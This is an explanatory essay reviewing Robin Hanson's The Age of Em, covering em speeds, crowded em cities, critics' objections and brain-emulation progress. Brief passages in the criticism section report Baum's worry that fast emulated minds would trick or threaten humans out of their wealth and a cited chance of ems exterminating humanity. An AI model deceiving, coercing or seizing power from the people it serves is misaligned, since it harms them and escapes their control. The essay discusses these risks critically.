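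In *Scales*, a chapter of the book, Hanson estimates the speed above which this stops working. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second. Circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. Neurons also take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch ten billion times as quickly. If a program needs 10,000 of those circuit cycles to compute one neuron firing, the em can run a million times faster than a human. The comparison of signal speeds rests on physics, provided the em's brain is no larger than a human one, but the 10,000 cycles are an assumption about software that nobody has written. Hanson adds that the limit would be lower if energy and cooling were expensive.

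At the slowest speeds, memory sets the limit. An em at half speed needs half the processing but just as much storage, so slowing down eventually saves almost nothing. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports that Hanson used this reasoning to put the slowest useful speed anywhere from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. This wide range may explain why the talk has ems a billion times slower than humans, while the book has "at least" a million times slower, a cautious figure at the edge of the range. The difference would matter little to a retiree, who would experience a two-year em era as about a minute at a millionth of human speed, or a sixteenth of a second at a billionth.

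Hanson calls an em that runs at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em, and he treats this speed as typical. Jobs change as the economy doubles, and workers would rather not see their skills go out of date mid-career. Hanson explained in an interview that ems therefore want to fit a whole career, perhaps a century of subjective time, into one doubling. If the em economy doubles in a month, a kilo-em would experience that month as about 83 years. Humans now live through a doubling about every 15 years, so the em economy would seem to its workers to change five or six times more slowly than ours does to us.

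The thousand-fold speed follows from the monthly doubling and has no separate support from physics. If the economy doubled once a year, an em running at a hundred times human speed could fit a century-long career into one doubling. The era would last more calendar years but feel about as long to ems. At a thousand times human speed, a year or two is one or two thousand subjective years, which is why Hanson says so short an age would seem to last for millennia.

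The minority of ems with robotic bodies need ones that suit their speed. Hanson notes in *Fast Em Bosses*, on Overcoming Bias, that human reaction times roughly match the fraction of a second in which our limbs naturally swing or vibrate. Smaller limbs have shorter periods. If an arm is a thousand times shorter and its hand moves at the same physical speed, a gesture takes a thousandth of the time. A kilo-em would therefore feel natural in a body about two millimetres tall, a thousandth of human height.

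Gravity accelerates small and large bodies equally. A two-millimetre robot takes about a fiftieth of a second to fall its own height, which the kilo-em experiences as 20 seconds. These proportions are physically sound, but whether such a body could be built is a separate question, and the computer that runs the mind would presumably have to be nearby.

### Why ems crowd together

Fast minds notice delays that humans do not. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so a kilo-em takes a tenth of a millisecond, or 100,000 nanoseconds. Light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, as Conversable Economist's *The Physicality of Technology* (2024) mentions in discussing high-speed share trading, so it covers 30 kilometres in 100,000 nanoseconds. Because signals must travel both ways, two kilo-ems can talk without noticeable delay only if they are within 15 kilometres of each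 other. Between London and New York, the round-trip delay would feel like about 37 seconds to them.

Better hardware cannot overcome this limit, and optical fibre, which carries light at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, would reduce it to ten kilometres. But the limit depends on how much delay ems will tolerate. Keith Henson allowed two subjective seconds and concluded that minds running a million times faster than ours would live in clusters about 300 metres in radius. Hanson discusses this proposal in *Henson On Ems* on Overcoming Bias. With the same subjective delay, kilo-ems could be 300 kilometres apart.

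Hanson replied to Henson that ease of conversation has never had much effect on the size of cities, which has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. He argues that em cities would be large because ems would not have to commute. Ems gain from being near one another as humans do, but those at kilo-em speed or slower can meet anyone in the city virtually without moving their hardware, so crowding does not congest the streets. How large the cities would get is much less clear. Hanson has noted that typical groups grew from about thirty foragers to a thousand farmers to a million people in industrial times. Each number is roughly the square of the last, so if the pattern continued, the next would be a trillion. He calls this a very rough guess, and it has even less evidence behind it than the growth trend.

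A one-hour physical journey lasts nearly six subjective weeks for a kilo-em, and a seven-month flight to Mars would last almost six centuries. Ems can send themselves as data, but goods still have to be shipped, and in an economy that doubles every month, money tied up in a cargo for a month could have doubled elsewhere. Hanson therefore expects cities to make most of what they need locally and most war to be cyber war.

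All this hardware in one place gives off a lot of heat. Hanson expects pipes carrying icy slurry in and near-boiling water out to fill about half the city's volume. The pipes branch like blood vessels, and readers on Overcoming Bias quote him as saying that the share they fill grows only as the logarithm of the city's volume. This would allow very large cities, though one reader pointed out that if the share keeps growing, the pipes must eventually fill the whole city. Another replied that engineers could also raise the pressure.

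The physics of the coolant supports Hanson. Warming water from freezing to boiling absorbs about 20 times as much heat as the five-degree rise in Henson's design, and melting the ice first absorbs additional heat. The amount of heat to remove is much less certain. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at the same efficiency a kilo-em would use 20 kilowatts, and a billion kilo-ems would use as much energy as the whole world does now. Hanson expects many billions of ems. His cities depend heavily on the assumption that ems will run on reversible hardware, which wastes much less energy when it runs slowly. He expects this hardware to be far more efficient than a brain.

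High rents would make the centres taller and deeper, as they do in human cities, and fill them with the densest computing hardware available. In the book's *Infrastructure* chapter, Hanson warns that the temperatures, pressures, vibrations and chemicals inside might be toxic to humans, who would then have to stay out of most of the city. The city's transport would not suit them either, and few could afford the rent. They would have the rest of the world largely to themselves, since even a short trip out of town takes an em weeks.

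## What reviewers argued and what has happened since

Nearly all the published criticism concerns Hanson's book, but the technology journalist Steven Levy criticized the talk. In a passage that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Levy wrote that Hanson had "simply labeled his sci-fi fantasy as non-fiction". Hanson replied that his analysis rests on theory and on stated assumptions about technology. He also complained, fairly, that Levy had not named a single claim he doubted. The book's reviewers raised more specific objections.

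### Which people employers would copy

Hanson infers what ems are like mostly from what humans are like. Caplan argued on Bet On It that this fails because employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In that case, Caplan (2016) estimated, at least 90 per cent of the book's details are wrong.

In a post on slavery, Caplan explained how employers might control ems. Employers today have to treat workers fairly well partly because they cannot tell exactly how much each one can do. With ems, they could test a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then threaten all the other copies with pain if they achieve less.

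In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that workers have varied greatly in how hard they work and how much they submit. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and people today can still understand them by analogy with themselves. He added that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical work. In *Caplan Debate Status*, after reading up on the economics of slavery, he still found no reason to expect all ems to be slaves or to lack human personalities.

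The two men also tried to measure their disagreement. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan judged claims on five random pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 23 passages and set aside four where he thought Caplan had misread him, quibbled over a word or declined to judge. That left 12 disagreements out of 19, or 63 per cent. Half of the 12 came from the robot-like premise, and without it Hanson put his error rate at 31 per cent, which counts all six of those claims as correct. Leaving them out gives six disagreements out of 13, or 46 per cent. Three of Caplan's seven agreements were with claims he called very vague. Five pages are too few to judge the book, but docility evidently explains only part of Caplan's objections.

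Hanson and Caplan both expect employers to copy whoever is most productive. Hanson's evidence is that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. But those people can resign, so they only show who works best when free to leave. Caplan had already pointed out that free workers would quit if an employer used pain. Hanson probably has the better case for work that needs initiative. But em employers could settle the question by experiment, and competition would push them to try.

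Hanson reports that Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times found it old-fashioned to predict that male ems will want youthful, nurturing partners and female ems will want partners with wealth and status. He replied that he had cited research on mate preferences. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan quotes Hanson's more general reason, that ems inherit human desires even when those desires no longer serve a purpose. This is reasonable for a newly scanned em but less reliable later on, because Hanson also expects that ems may alter their minds to suppress sexual desire.

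### What an em's life would be worth

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics but worried about where competition would lead. Hanson allows for "tweaks", small changes to an emulated brain that nobody fully understands. Alexander, a psychiatrist, pointed out that drugs can already suppress sexual desire and sharpen concentration. Researchers could apply such effects to one region of an em's brain, with no body to suffer side effects. They could test each tweak on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. They could also stimulate the brain's reward centre directly, and an employer might control the stimulation.

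Alexander feared this would produce workers who could think only about the task in front of them. He compared the result to what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land, in which automated companies trade with one another and grow without serving any human purpose.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that much of what looks like slack is useful. He argued that breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, that letting the mind wander helps people notice hidden problems, and that people who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He also thought Alexander undervalued work. Alexander held a demanding full-time job and wrote long essays on the side, which Hanson said made him the kind of person an em economy would copy.

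This is a good answer for the first ems, and Hanson offered no long-term assurances. But a typical em would experience the era as a thousand years or more, and a firm that found a tweak that raised productivity by even a few per cent could copy the improved worker throughout a trade. Human habits would survive only until someone found a more productive substitute, so Alexander's fear seems much more plausible for the later part of the era.

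Steven Poole, reviewing the book for the Guardian, called its future "quite horrific for everyone involved". He said he would treat an offer to upload him and destroy his body as a threat of murder, and he expected ems, who have human minds, to feel the same about losing copies. In *Guardian on Age of Em*, Hanson accepted that the first scans will destroy the brain, but said a few volunteers out of billions would be enough, and that each would earn trillions if there were only a few. He did not find the em world appalling, and said he would be disappointed if seeing it up close changed his mind.

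Hanson argues that ems would be free of hunger and could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. He asks readers to see this world as its typical residents would. Alexander granted that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds if everyone is happy to work 18 hours a day. But they would be happy because employers had selected people who feel that way, and he noted that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment. The two men disagree about whose values to use in judging the result, so more facts about ems would not settle the dispute.

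It also matters whether ems are conscious. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that if they are not, replacing humans with them could destroy most of what makes life worth living. Hanson can set consciousness aside when he predicts what ems do, but anyone judging whether their world would be good has to consider it.

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review in the journal *Futures*, Baum (2017) objected to the book's proposal for subsidies to speed up the arrival of ems. He expected that ems clever enough to dominate the economy would trick or threaten humans out of their wealth, and he called Hanson's position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that clever people have never taken everything from the less clever, and that he had tried not to take much of a position on the em world's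 overall value.

The historical comparison is weak because no human has ever thought a thousand times faster than the people around them. Proposing to hasten the transition also means taking a position on it. After a public debate in 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent. Even a much smaller risk would be a strong reason not to hasten the transition.

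### Extrapolating from social science

Baum welcomed Hanson's use of social science but found some of the extrapolation strained. For example, Hanson supports his claim about em cities with a press article on the size of Amazon's data centres. Hanson replied that ems would not congest their cities, which is better support for the claim than the article.

Baum also thought Hanson had built his own tastes into the future he described, especially his liking for prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes to pool what they know. Hanson answered that futurists routinely imagine better machines and should imagine better institutions too. That is true in general, but it does not show that ems would adopt the institutions he favours. Alexander compared this kind of reasoning to the engineer John Watkins's forecast in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient. Hanson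 had cited Watkins as a success, but Alexander checked all 28 of Watkins's predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct.

Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expected the book to become a classic, but he noted the standard criticism that each detail added to a scenario makes it more compelling and less likely. If a scenario has 20 independent details and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all are right is 12 per cent. Hanson's defence is that he describes the middle of a large cluster of similar futures. Sandberg suggested testing how large that cluster is by looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would radically alter the outcome.

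The economist Tyler Cowen cared less about the forecast. According to Hanson's round-up of reviews, Cowen valued the book partly as a "Straussian commentary", one with a hidden message about the present world. The book can succeed as commentary even if nobody ever builds an em.

### Can anyone copy a brain?

Sandberg, who has worked extensively on brain emulation, thought Hanson made too little effort to show that it is plausible. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, expects researchers to map the wiring of a dead, sliced brain in the coming decades, but he doubts that they could then make it run. Voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but the circuits treat each one as a 0 or a 1. This "digital abstraction layer" lets a programmer copy the software and ignore the physics. Engineers designed chips to have this layer, but brains evolved, and Jones sees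 no reason to expect a similar layer in them. An emulator might therefore have to model the molecules involved in plasticity, the changes in connections through which a brain learns.

In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson answered that evolution does design. He pointed to artificial replacements for organs and to working emulations of the signals entering and leaving the brain, such as those from the eyes and ears. These examples are reasonable evidence about signals but much weaker evidence about learning.

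*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, describes rapid progress in mapping brains. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording brain activity is further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to show each electrical spike. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

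At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure agrees with a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, which Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* as $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Software could eventually do most of the correcting, which would leave mainly the cost of imaging. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, puts the cost of scanning a human brain at around $100 billion with electron microscopes. That could fall to perhaps $4 billion with a method that swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve the connections. Both of the essay's figures are rough estimates made with help from the AI model Claude.

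Learning remains the main obstacle. According to the essay, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is BAAIWorm, a model of a roundworm with about 300 neurons. It reproduces basic movements but cannot learn, because the strengths of its connections are fixed. A human emulation with fixed connection strengths might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but the plumber in Hanson's talk works for two hours and has to remember at the end what was under the sink at the start. Jones was right to single out plasticity. But the rules for how cells change would probably be the same in nearly everyone, as Hanson assumes for his cell models, so researchers might have to solve the problem only once.

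Early ems would also be expensive to run. The essay estimates that one em at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold its connections in memory. By its estimates of processing power, a kilo-em would need roughly 4 to 15 million, out of about 40 million equivalent chips expected worldwide by the end of 2026. But the key findings of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identify data as the bottleneck, and hardware will get cheaper while researchers collect it. The report also suggests that faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, may be possible within the decade. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, which is compatible with Hanson's "within perhaps a century".

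### Which comes first

In the book, Hanson supported his estimate that AI software might take centuries to reach human ability by asking experienced researchers how far their own fields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, and at that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Alexander objected that Hanson had given these conversations more weight than surveys in which hundreds of AI researchers gave dates less than 50 years away. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when emulation would be ready. Alexander also argued that engineers usually succeed before they can copy biology, as they did when they built cars without artificial muscles and aeroplanes without flapping wings.

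Events have supported Alexander's view. By late 2026, AI systems could prove long-standing mathematical conjectures and often finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, and nobody had copied a brain to build them. The 2026 essay predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive within five to ten years, well before human emulation. It estimates that emulation would take about another year or more even with superintelligent help, because somebody would still have to slice, stain and image brain tissue. Ems might then enter an economy that AI workers already dominate.

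In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated contribution to Blaze Media that discusses GPT-3 and DALL-E, Hanson still thought emulations a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. He gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He wrote that impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that in 1983 they had persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley. He preferred to track AI's share of world income, which was low and rising very slowly.

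Hanson has good reason to distrust demonstrations, but income share is a poor measure of AI progress. Firms take time to adopt a technology, and AI that gets cheaper can do more work without earning more. Given the state of the worm simulations, the view that ems will probably come first is now hard to defend.

### The odds Hanson gave

An interviewer who spoke to Hanson in October 2016 reported that he put the chance of the scenario at 1 in 1,000. In the book, Hanson gives "much less than one in a thousand" as the chance that events match the exact scenario, which is a much narrower claim. He expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of futures if his key assumptions hold, and to at least 10 per cent overall. He told Horgan that the em scenario had at least a 1 per cent chance of happening.

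In a later, undated post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson quoted the overall figure as 5 per cent and raised it to 80. He argued that AI's main advantage over people is fast-improving hardware, which ems would share. He added that human minds are better integrated than ordinary software, so ems should stay competitive at many jobs unless one team suddenly invents an AI that is better at nearly everything. He thought the book would still be fairly relevant even if working ems earned only 10 per cent of world income.

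Hanson called the 80 per cent unconditional, but the bet he offered starts only once an em is as cheap as the median human worker. If that never happens, nobody can win or lose. He predicted that no single team would leave all the others behind, and so far he has been right, since several companies have AI models of similar ability. The lack of a clear leader helps ems only if they arrive while there is still work that other AI does worse.

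### Copied workers who are not human

Some of the scenario may apply to AI that can be copied but does not resemble a person. Sandberg thinks the argument for very rapid growth is fairly robust whether or not the AI resembles a person. Ozyrus (2023), in *Welcome to the decade of Em*, compared ems directly with language models and wrote that Hanson had not anticipated programs such as AutoGPT, which let a model work through a series of tasks by itself. Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expects only modest differences between ems and other AI, because he thinks employers would choose robot-like people anyway.

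The book's account of psychology and social life is much harder to apply to AI designed from scratch. Hanson chose ems partly because a copied human is more predictable than a designed AI. Alexander expected any such AI to be "totally inhuman", without the friendships, families and holidays that fill the book. He still thought Hanson's account of humans living on their investments could hold, at least for a while. Caplan is more optimistic about how humans would fare if the workers are not human-like, because he expects docile machines to leave their owners in charge and human-like ems to turn on them. Hanson expects similarly fast growth with either kind of worker, but he thinks a world of ems would keep far more of what people value.
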